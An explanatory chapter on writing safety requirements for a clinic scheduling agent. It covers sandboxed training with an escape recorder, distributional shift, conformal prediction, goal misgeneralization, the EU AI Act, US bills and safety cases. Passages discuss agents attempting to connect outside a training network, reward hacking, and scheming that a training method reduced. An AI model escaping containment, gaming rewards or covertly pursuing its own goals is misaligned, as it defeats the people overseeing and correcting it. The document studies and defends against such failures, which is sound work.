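> During training, the agent shall not change the clinic's live records, message a real person or connect to a computer outside the training network. This applies to every episode, including those in runs the developer later discards. The agent shall train on a copy of the appointment software with invented patients. A recorder that the agent cannot alter shall log every attempt to connect outside the network and stop the run within one minute. The run shall not resume until someone outside the training team has explained the attempt in writing. To check this, an independent inspector shall confirm that no cable or wireless link joins the training network to any other. Testers shall spend five days trying to reach a dummy server outside the network,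 using a model at least as capable as the agent, and no attempt may succeed. They shall also trigger 299 harmless connection attempts at random moments, and the recorder shall log each one and stop the run on time. The finished agent shall complete at least 240 of 300 unseen tickets correctly and without breaking a rule, on a separate copy of the software.

The 299 triggered attempts support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the recorder misses at most 1 in 100 attempts of those kinds. The attempts take about 50 hours in total, at ten minutes for each stop and restart. The minimum of 240 tickets corresponds to a safe success rate of 80%.

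A limit of zero escapes has to rest on the absence of a connecting cable, because no number of training episodes without an escape could establish it. After 100,000 such episodes, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the escape rate of about 3 in 100,000, which would mean an average of three escapes in another run of the same length.

The copy of the live system is the weakest part, because its invented patients don't call when a reminder fails to arrive. The agent will first encounter such reactions on the live system, where this requirement no longer applies. The developer could make the copy more realistic by connecting it to the real telephone and referral services, but it would then fail the inspector's check that no cable connects it to an outside network.

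## Robustness to distributional shift

An agent trained on a copy of the clinic's software will eventually work for real patients, whose tickets differ from those in its training. A distributional shift is any difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used.

Robustness to such shifts makes two demands. The system should perform acceptably when conditions change, and it should recognise when they have changed too much for that. Each demand needs its own test, because a system can meet one and fail the other. An agent that can't read Polish but passes every Polish ticket to staff fails only the first. An agent that handles most Polish tickets well, but never notices the ones it has misread, fails only the second. (Inputs that an attacker chooses belong to security, and a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test is a problem of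 validity.)

### What can change

Let x be a ticket and y the right response to it.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, p(x) (covariate shift) | The right response to a given ticket | Patients start writing tickets with chatbots |
| The outcome frequencies, p(y) (label shift) | How tickets of each kind read | During a flu outbreak, urgent tickets rise from 5% to 20% |
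| The relation between them, p(y given x) (concept shift) | Often the tickets themselves | A consultant stops seeing children on Fridays, so a booking that used to be right is now wrong |

A program can detect new kinds of input by comparing this month's tickets with last year's. But when the right response to a ticket changes, the tickets themselves may look the same, so only someone who knows the right response can detect the change.

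When the frequency of different cases changes, the same output from a system can mean something different. Suppose the agent flags 90% of urgent tickets and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the share of urgent tickets rises from 5% to 20%, the share of its flags that are right rises from about 49% to 82%. A receptionist who has learned that about half the flags are wrong may then ignore flags that deserve attention.

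Agents can also cause the shift themselves. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that agents' actions change the environment they work in, and that their tools' interfaces change over time. If the clinic agent answers within a minute, for example, patients may start sending it questions they used to ask by phone.

### What an average hides

Suppose the agent handles 99% of common tickets correctly and 60% of rare ones. If a share r of all tickets is rare, its overall success rate is

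0.99 × (1 − r) + 0.60 × r = 0.99 − 0.39r.

The same agent scores 97.05% when 5% of tickets are rare and 83.4% when 40% are. It would meet a requirement to handle at least 95% of tickets correctly in the first case but not in the second. Its score drops below 95% once rare tickets exceed about 10% of the total, so whether it meets the requirement depends partly on how often the clinic's patients send rare tickets.

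Separate thresholds for common and rare tickets solve the problem of a changing mix, because no mix can score below the worse group as long as the success rate within each group stays the same. But they take more testing. A random sample of 300 tickets contains only about 15 rare ones, and even if the agent handles all 15 correctly, its failure rate on rare tickets could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. The tester therefore has to seek out rare tickets, which is possible only for kinds that somebody has thought of.

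### A bound on the error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a yes-or-no classifier can do after a shift. Let h be the classifier, S the conditions it trained in and T the new ones. Apart from an allowance for sampling error,

error in T ≤ error in S + ½ × d(S, T) + λ.

The divergence d measures how much the inputs in S and T differ, as far as classifiers of the same type as h can detect. Any two such classifiers disagree on some fraction of the inputs in S and some fraction in T, and d is twice the largest gap between these fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, in S plus in T, that any single classifier of this type could achieve. If the error in S is 3%, d is 0.2 and λ is 4%, then the error in T is at most 3% + 10% + 4% = 17%.

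The clinic can measure the error in S before deployment. It can estimate d only after tickets from the new conditions arrive, but it doesn't need to know the right answers for them. One approach is to train a second classifier to tell old tickets from new ones; the worse this classifier does, the more alike the two sets of tickets are.

Measuring λ requires correct answers for the new tickets, and a clinic with enough of them could measure the agent's error directly. Ben-David and colleagues expect the labelling rules in S and T to differ little in practice. That is reasonable for their spam filter example, since people mostly agree about what spam is, but a clinic can change its rules overnight. Suppose a new rule reverses the correct answer for 30% of tickets, but the tickets still read the same. Then d is zero, but any fixed classifier is wrong about each of those tickets either before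 or after the change, so λ is at least 30%.

The sampling allowance is another obstacle because it grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of classifier is. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and 10,000 tickets from each set of conditions, the allowance is about 5.6, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. The bound is therefore more useful for deciding what to monitor than for certifying a large model.

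### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's size. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. To sort tickets by type, the clinic might proceed as follows:

1. Take 99 tickets that the model did not train on and whose right labels staff know.
2. Score each ticket as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label.
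3. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new ticket, keep every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The new ticket's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 90. The agent can act if the set contains one label and ask staff if it contains several. The guarantee still holds for a poor model, but the sets are larger.

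The guarantee is again an average. If 5% of tickets were rare, it would hold even with sets that contained the right label for 92% of common tickets but only 52% of rare ones.

Conformal prediction also requires exchangeability, meaning the old and new tickets could swap places without changing any probabilities. A shift breaks this assumption. In one example from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the data drifted over time, and coverage (the share of sets containing the right answer) stayed far below the 90% target for a long stretch.

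Even the way an operator runs a language model matters. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models under 12 combinations of numerical precision and temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less even. In one comparison, the models answered multiple-choice questions with weights compressed to four bits and a temperature of 0.5. Coverage was 90.2% when the threshold came from the same settings. When the threshold came from other settings, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%, even though the questions came from the same source and nobody had retrained the models.

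Lowering the temperature can make a score threshold exclude the right label. Suppose a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second is right. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The right label's score, which is one minus its probability, rises from 0.70 to 0.80, so a threshold of 0.75 now excludes it.

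The effect varied between models and tasks, and coverage sometimes rose above the target, so no fixed correction would work. Doula and Mühlhäuser describe a cautious remedy of finding a threshold for every combination of settings and using the largest. This restores the guarantee for the settings tested but makes the sets larger.

For other shifts, a tester can give more weight to old examples that resemble the new conditions. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this is feasible mainly when only the inputs or only the outcome frequencies change. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to questions from new subjects and reports better coverage than the standard method. Reweighting old tickets doesn't help with the consultant's Fridays, because the answers recorded as correct are out of date.

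### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The second demand is to recognise when conditions have changed too much, which requires a detector that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The developer has examples of only the familiar inputs but must prepare for unfamiliar inputs of any kind.

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs in general. One obstacle is that inputs from the old and new distributions can overlap. The same message, "Please move my appointment to Thursday", could come from a patient at the old site or from one at a new site with different rules. The researchers' extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), concludes that we should not expect any detector to work everywhere.

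Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because many boundaries between them fit the same examples. Suppose a detector has seen appointments of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. Those examples alone don't show whether 25 minutes is familiar. But if we also assume that unfamiliar lengths always differ from familiar ones by more than 6 minutes, then 25 must be familiar, because it is only 5 minutes from 20. A length of 50 minutes could still be unfamiliar, so the detector should flag it.

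Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that a minimum distance of this kind makes detection learnable. They suggest that detectors may do well on standard tests because the test data happen to have convenient properties like this one. A high score on those tests is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on the clinic's tickets, where one changed word can matter. An evidence clause should name the kinds of unfamiliar input it covers.

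It should also limit false alarms. If 2 of the clinic's 40 daily tickets are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises about as many false alarms as true ones.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A system can fail in new conditions without losing any skill. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges monsters and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

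The CoinRun agent's failure is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent earns little reward in new conditions because it competently pursues a different goal from the one its designer rewarded. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward on every training level, and the second was apparently easier to learn. This differs from a capability failure, such as falling into a pit. It also differs from reward hacking, because the reward in CoinRun was correct.

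Accuracy tests also miss the problem if the test levels resemble the training levels, because both goals then earn perfect scores, however many levels the tester runs. Even on changed levels, a score can misleadingly suggest partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment, an agent trained in the ordinary way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Better dodging of monsters and lava could explain the difference.

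The tester therefore needs cases where the two goals require different actions, and should count how often the agent achieves each goal. Suppose that in all of the clinic agent's training tickets, the writer was also the patient. A mother now asks the agent to move her son's appointment. If it moves her own appointment instead, it has pursued the wrong goal, but if it crashes the calendar, that is a capability failure. Pursuing the wrong goal calls for more varied training tickets, while a capability failure may call for a better model.

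A little variety in training can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. In both cases the researchers knew which feature to vary, but the clinic's developer might not think of mothers and sons.

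### Measurements on language models and agents

WILDS, a benchmark from 2021, collected ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, such as images from new hospitals or new wildlife cameras. Models trained in the standard way did substantially worse on the shifted data. WILDS is now mainly of historical interest for systems like the clinic agent, because the models it tested only made predictions and took no actions.

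Newer tests change an agent's surroundings. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied users' requests, the available tools, what the tools returned and the subject area. Agents performed worse to varying degrees, whether they were trained on examples or by reinforcement learning. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) changed which of several equivalent tools was reliable partway through a session, without telling the agent. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while the leading ones kept calling the reliable tools alongside the others.

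Short tests can miss shifts that occur late. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) had agents manage a simulated company's money for 132 months. Most failures occurred around months 40 to 60, when business conditions worsened, so a three-year test would have missed them. The human baseline had saved more than $150 million beforehand, while most agents stayed near their initial $15 million. Only one agent, running on the small model Qwen3.5-9B, built a comparable reserve and survived the downturn.

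These tests use different tasks and measures, so their results can't be combined into a single figure for how much agents' performance drops under shift. But they show that a success rate from a frozen test environment is poor evidence of how an agent will perform in a changing one.

### Operational domains

Engineers often avoid the general problem by restricting a system to an operational domain, a stated range of conditions in which it has been shown to be safe. A self-driving car's domain might be motorways, which are easier than city streets. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the car must detect whether it is inside its domain and disengage when it is not. They also suggest dividing a domain into smaller ones, each with its own simple guard. In a traffic jam the guard might be radar with emergency braking, while on an open motorway it might monitor the road further ahead and control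 the speed.

This answer requires a list of the conditions, which nobody can write for a general-purpose language model. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the model's hazards include those of every function people might use it for, in every environment. "Text in English" would be a checkable domain, but it covers tasks as different as moving an appointment and choosing a child's dose of morphine.

The clinic can still specify a domain for its own agent, because it decides which work the agent does. A conventional program can check some of the conditions, such as the site a ticket came from, the version of each tool and the model's settings. Checking a ticket's subject requires another model, which is subject to all the limits of detection. *Science of Safe AI* raises a harder problem for medicine, where each new patient may differ from everyone in the training data.

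A developer can also easily improve the score by narrowing the domain. If the agent in the earlier example hands all rare tickets to staff, it scores 99% on the rest, but staff receive 16 tickets a day when 40% of tickets are rare. The requirement therefore has to specify how much of the work the agent must handle, and the clinic needs people who can do the rest.

### A draft requirement for the clinic agent

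The draft tests performance inside the domain separately from recognition of its edge:

The agent shall work only on tickets inside its domain and hand all others to staff without changing any record. The domain is English-language tickets from the clinic's two current sites about booking, moving or cancelling an appointment. It applies only to the model, settings, tools and clinic rules in force during the test. The agent shall handle at least 90% of tickets correctly in each of four groups: common tickets, rare tickets, tickets that patients write with a chatbot, and tickets that one person writes about another's appointment. To check this, an independent tester shall run 100 tickets from each group, and the agent shall make at most four errors in any group, counting needless handovers as errors. The tester shall also choose five kinds of ticket outside the domain, without telling the developer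 which, and run 59 tickets of each kind. The agent shall hand over all of them. Every month, staff shall check the agent's handling of 60 random live tickets against the clinic's current rules. If they find more than five errors, or if anyone changes the model, settings, tools or rules, the agent shall hand over every ticket until it passes the test again. Staff shall show in a one-day drill that they can manage without the agent.

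An agent that is right only 90% of the time in some group would pass that group's test about 2% of the time, so the test meets the 95% standard. The 59 handovers also give 95% confidence that the agent recognises at least 95% of tickets of each kind tested. The monthly check would catch a fall in the success rate to 80% about 99% of the time, but it would usually miss a fall to 95%.

The draft is weakest against unannounced changes. If the consultant stops seeing children on Fridays and the clinic doesn't hear of it, the tickets look the same and the agent keeps booking children on Fridays. Staff checking its work mark those bookings as correct because they are also using the old rule. The clinic finds out when a parent and child arrive for an appointment and the consultant isn't there.

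## What laws, standards and auditors require

The clinic can write requirements like these into its contract with the developer. A government has a harder job because one set of rules has to cover clinics, banks and police forces, whose systems do different things. It also has to decide what kind of rule to make.

### Rules about designs, results and plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work that they target. A design rule ("technology-based" in the paper) prescribes the equipment or steps a company must use. A result rule ("performance-based") sets an outcome and leaves the method open. A process rule ("management-based") requires the company to study its own risks and plan how to deal with them.

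For the clinic agent, a design rule might require a separate access layer in front of patient records. A result rule might allow at most one double booking per 1,000 tickets. A process rule might require the developer to analyse the hazards and set its own limit for each.

Each kind of rule requires the regulator to know different things. To write a good design rule, the regulator has to know which design works for every company. This is realistic only if the companies work alike and their technology changes slowly. A result rule works if the regulator can measure the outcome accurately and cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer recommend process rules where neither set of conditions holds, but the regulator must then be able to tell a good plan from a bad one.

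Food safety is one example. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveals microbes. Under rules issued in 1996, meat and poultry companies must find the points in production where they can control a hazard, set a limit for each, monitor it and keep records. Companies choose the limits, and inspectors can read the records and take their own samples.

Process rules mostly suit AI systems, which vary widely, change quickly and can do harm that is hard to measure. But some properties of these systems are easy to inspect. For example, if a regulator can count double bookings with a script, it has little reason to accept only a plan to avoid them.

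### Why a developer would comply

A company will plan voluntarily only if it expects the plan to be worth more than it costs. Suppose a hazard analysis costs the clinic agent's developer €5,000 and the developer expects to gain €3,000 from the resulting repairs. Without a rule, the developer skips the analysis. A rule with an expected penalty of more than €2,000 for skipping it would make the analysis worth doing.

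Suppose the analysis reveals a missing alert, and adding it would cost the developer €10,000 more than the developer would gain from it. The developer will add the alert only if the expected penalty for leaving it out is above €10,000. If inspectors catch one offender in 20, the fine has to be above €200,000. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that penalising only the failure to carry out a plan can discourage companies from planning, because a company can avoid having to repair faults by not looking for them.

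Requiring companies to plan is sometimes enough to get them to act. Massachusetts required companies to look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals but didn't require them to adopt any. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is encouraging, though some of those facilities may have carried out only one cheap project out of ten.

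Baum adds that an outside rule's success can depend on how developers react to it. Dog owners generally obey laws about cleaning up after their dogs, although the authorities rarely enforce them. But some people think that a ban on flag burning in the United States would lead to more flag burning, as a protest. Baum therefore wants to change what developers value, for example by building social norms and having people they respect argue for beneficial AI.

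Baum's examples come from outside AI because there was little research on how AI developers respond to such measures. Still, the argument is plausible for anything a test leaves out. A developer who doesn't want to comply can train an agent to pass the double-booking test and ignore lost referrals, while a willing one will check for both problems. Regulators can't inspect willingness, so the evidence for a requirement has to be good enough to catch developers who would rather not comply.

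### Three articles of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 uses all three kinds of rule. Its strictest duties for AI systems on the market apply to those it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is used for something on a fixed list, which includes education and law enforcement, or if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as an MRI scanner. The clinic agent probably isn't high-risk, since it maintains appointment software and doesn't diagnose anybody. It might be if it ranked emergency patients, because emergency triage is on the list.

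These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the amendment moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The current version of *Article 15* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 9 is a process rule that requires the provider, usually the developer, to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) divides this duty into five parts: the management system, identifying and estimating risks, measures to reduce them, conditions for operation (including user training), and testing. The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. A developer therefore breaks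 the rule by choosing the threshold after seeing the results, but may still comply with an undemanding threshold chosen beforehand.

Article 14 is closer to a design rule. The provider must build the system so that people can understand its limits, override it, and stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The safe-state requirement covers an agent that someone stops halfway through moving 300 appointments, but the article sets no time limit. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is a weak safeguard given how often experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions.

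Article 15 of the EU AI Act looks like a rule about results, since it requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The Act treats robustness, which concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, separately from cybersecurity, much as engineers separate accidents from attacks. For cybersecurity, the 2024 text (reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX) requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists kinds of attack, such as data poisoning, but doesn't specify an attacker's skill, access or number of attempts. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

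### Counting the requirements

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 9 to 15 into single obligations. They divided the text at each paragraph, list item and word such as "shall", which gave 111 candidates. After removing permissions, duties of public authorities and sentences that only introduced others, they had 87 requirements. Four AI engineers then sorted these by whether they mainly concerned a risk specific to AI, a management process or a document:

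| Articles | Requirements | AI risk | Process | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (risk management) | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 14 (human oversight) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| All of 9 to 15 | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

More than two thirds of the requirements therefore concern processes or documents. The exact split is uncertain because all four engineers worked at the same institution, and they agreed least about which requirements concern an AI risk (0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement).

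Schnitzer and colleagues also listed 40 sources of risk that the articles address, including data poisoning, automation bias and the lack of a way to stop the system. They found no explicit mention of distributional shift, although the phrase "perform consistently" implies some protection against it. Reward hacking is not on the list either. The closest entry is bias that reinforces itself through feedback loops, which Amodei and colleagues named as one of six causes of reward hacking. A provider must still address unlisted risks if they are foreseeable, because Article 9 covers them.

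### What "appropriate" accuracy leaves open

In Article 15, accuracy means how well a system performs its intended task, not just its share of correct answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the article lets the provider choose which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and what score is good enough.

The first two choices can decide which of two systems looks better. Suppose two versions of the clinic agent flag urgent tickets, and each handles 100 tickets that really are urgent:

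| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent tickets flagged | 96 | 80 |
| Urgent tickets missed | 4 | 20 |
| False alarms | 144 | 20 |

Recall is the share of urgent tickets that the agent flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. Version A has a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.40, while version B scores 0.80 on both. Developers often combine the two in an F-score,

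F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall),

where a larger β gives recall more weight. With β = 1, version A scores 0.56 and version B scores 0.80. With β = 3, version A scores 0.84 and version B still scores 0.80. The developer can therefore make either version look more accurate by choosing β. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the measures separately, so that outsiders can see which errors the developer accepted.

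The right threshold also depends on what the system replaces. An app that takes over skin checks from dermatologists should outperform them, but a lower score may be enough for one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner. The Act requires providers to document their measures and explain why they are suitable, so an inspector can at least examine the choice.

### Standards that are still missing

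The EU expects technical standards to supply the detail. European standards bodies write these "harmonised standards" at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to use them, but those that do are presumed to comply with the law. In January 2026, the standard for accuracy and robustness was still being drafted. In May, Schnitzer and colleagues described the harmonised standards as unfinished and at risk of further delay.

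Even a finished standard might not set the missing numerical thresholds. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to choose and document measures instead, because standards bodies usually avoid deciding which harms are acceptable. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, find no consensus on what level of robustness, accuracy or bias is good enough in a given setting, and expect much of the assessment to depend on expert judgement.

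That could lead to uneven results. An engineer assessing robustness will look for a benchmark and a number, while a lawyer will think about legal duties and the state of the art, and neither can easily check the other's work. One country's experts might accept a double-booking rate of 1 in 100 and another's might insist on 1 in 1,000. Buscemi and colleagues want assessors to record how they chose each threshold, so that later standards can build on their experience. This is sensible, but such lessons don't spread automatically. Buscemi and colleagues cite a review of ten years of regulatory sandboxes in finance, where companies test products under supervision. It found limited evidence that the sandboxes had improved the wider rules.

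Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a guide from a German research institute, divides the checks an inspector can make in the meantime into those with a yes-or-no answer and those that need judgement. An inspector can answer yes or no to whether the developer has completed and recorded robustness tests, but needs judgement to decide whether the tests were thorough or the accuracy thresholds suitable. An inspector who made only the yes-or-no checks could approve a system whose test report shows that it fails one time in ten.

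### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The language model inside the clinic agent may come under a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models. Article 55 sets extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties include evaluation, including adversarial testing, and adequate cybersecurity. Unlike Article 15, Article 55 doesn't mention robustness.

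The safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must assess four risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must define measurable levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions.

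The chapter requires developers to name the kinds of attacker that their security measures should stop, including insiders. Unlike Article 15, this gives an inspector part of a threat model. But the chapter is a process rule, because the developer chooses the risk levels. Two developers can therefore comply while accepting different levels of risk.

### American laws and the kill switch

California nearly adopted a design rule for control in its bill SB 1047. Before training one of the most expensive models, developers would have needed a way to shut it down fully. They would also have needed an independent audit every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

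A kill switch is attractive as a legal requirement because an inspector can ask to see it work. SB 1047 required a "prompt" shutdown without setting a time limit, and it covered only copies under the developer's control. A developer could not have switched off a model that other people had already downloaded. The bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. A single switch for every user is risky because a developer who used it to contain an attack elsewhere would also shut down the clinic's agent, along with every other customer's.

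California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly regulates how developers manage risk. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

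Another approach is to regulate the auditors. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give developers a reason to be audited, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules on independence. Such rules help, but even honest auditors also need a threshold to audit against.

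### The nine properties in law

| Property | Where it appears | Kind of rule | Measure or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | EU Article 9 | Process | Provider sets both before testing |
| Validity | EU Articles 9 and 15 | Process | Provider justifies its own measures |
| Security | EU Article 15; code of practice; SB 53 | Result in Article 15, otherwise process | Kinds of attack or attacker, but no success rate |
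| Control | EU Article 14; vetoed SB 1047 | Design | A way to stop the system, but no time limit |
| No negative side effects | EU Article 9, as risks to health, safety and rights | Process | None |
| No reward hacking | Not named; EU Article 15 covers feedback loops | Result | None |
| Scalable oversight | EU Article 14; SB 53 | Design in Article 14, process in SB 53 | No minimum share of faults that people must catch |
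| Safe exploration | Code of practice and SB 53, for the largest models | Process | Developer sets its own risk limits |
| Robustness to distributional shift | EU Article 15, by implication | Result | "Consistently", with no number |

None of these rules sets a maximum failure rate. Most of their figures define which models are covered, such as the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or how quickly a developer must report an incident. The provider therefore chooses the result it must achieve under Article 15, which makes the article work much like a process rule in practice.

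### A safety case for the clinic agent

When no single threshold is enough, a developer can offer a safety case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965.

The main claim for the clinic agent might be that it is safe enough to maintain the appointment software at the clinic's two sites for the next six months. Three smaller claims could support it:

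| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot change billing or medical records | A checked proof about the access layer and a five-day search for other routes | Every change has to pass through the layer |
| The agent rarely double-books | 3,000 test tickets without a double booking | The test tickets resemble those the agent will receive |
| Staff can stop the agent if something else goes wrong | 299 successful stops and 30 drills | Staff notice harm in ordinary work as often as in drills |

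A reviewer should examine the last column most closely. The double-booking test, for example, misses faults that build up over weeks, so the case also needs a proof about the calendar.

Writing the arguments down also reveals shared assumptions. The first and third claims both depend on the access layer. If the two protections failed independently, each with a probability of 1 in 100, both would fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000. But if there is a 1 in 50 chance that a forgotten password lets the agent bypass the layer, the probability that both fail is at least 1 in 50, which is 200 times as high.

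British safety law requires the operator to reduce the remaining risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator would probably have to move the billing records to a separate server, but probably wouldn't have to hire a programmer to watch the agent all night.

### What safety engineers object to

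Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that safety cases for frontier AI leave out much of the method used in established industries. In those industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. For frontier AI, researchers have mostly written cases that justify a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks.

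They also criticise individual arguments. In one published example, evidence appears directly below the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision somebody has already made.

Researchers who write safety cases for frontier AI have partly anticipated the objection, noting in one of their main frameworks that developers could adapt it to decide whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues reply that this still treats training and deployment as separate questions, even though choices in one affect risks in the other. OpenAI later proposed preparing documentation before training runs, which partly addresses their criticism.

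A stronger reply is that nobody can explain most of a network's weights the way an engineer can explain a turbine blade, so the argument for safety has to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from other industries may not transfer. One of their own examples of reducing risk also relies on tests, which showed that a training method cut scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own goals) from over 10% to under 1%.

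Their criticism is most useful for decisions that people made and can explain. The clinic agent's developer may be unable to explain a model weight, but it can record where the training tickets came from, which tasks rewarded cheating and why it kept those tasks. Without that record, the clinic can't tell whether a clean test result came from careful training or from ten attempts to pass.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases altogether because he thinks they make people reason worse. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. That describes the ideal fairly, but a company that wants to release a product has a reason to look only for evidence that it is safe. A written dissent from someone outside the team would help counter this bias.

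### Can a process rule miss its aim?

Guha and colleagues argued in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023) that common proposals, such as disclosure, registration, licensing and audits, may fail to achieve lawmakers' aims. The problem resembles reward hacking. Lawmakers want safe systems but require documents because those are easier to check, and companies then get better at producing documents.

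This objection applies to the EU articles. A provider could hold every required meeting, file every report and still choose a threshold that allows a double booking every day. Rules that require specific results would avoid that problem, but a rule set too early can also fail to achieve its purpose. If a law had required a high score on SWE-bench Verified, developers would have had to satisfy tests that rejected correct solutions.

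Process rules are therefore reasonable while the measures are poor, provided they produce something an inspector can later use. For AI, this means requiring developers to state the property, conditions, measure, threshold and evidence before testing, and to report every result in the same form. Buyers could then compare one developer's limit of 1 in 100 with another's 1 in 1,000, and regulators would learn which limits are achievable.

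Under the American meat rules, a company chooses its own limits but still breaks the law if it ships contaminated food, however good its plan. AI laws could apply the same rule to the few harms that an inspector can recognise without a new benchmark, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers. A risk plan could help the developer avoid such an offence, but it would not be a legal defence if the offence occurred.
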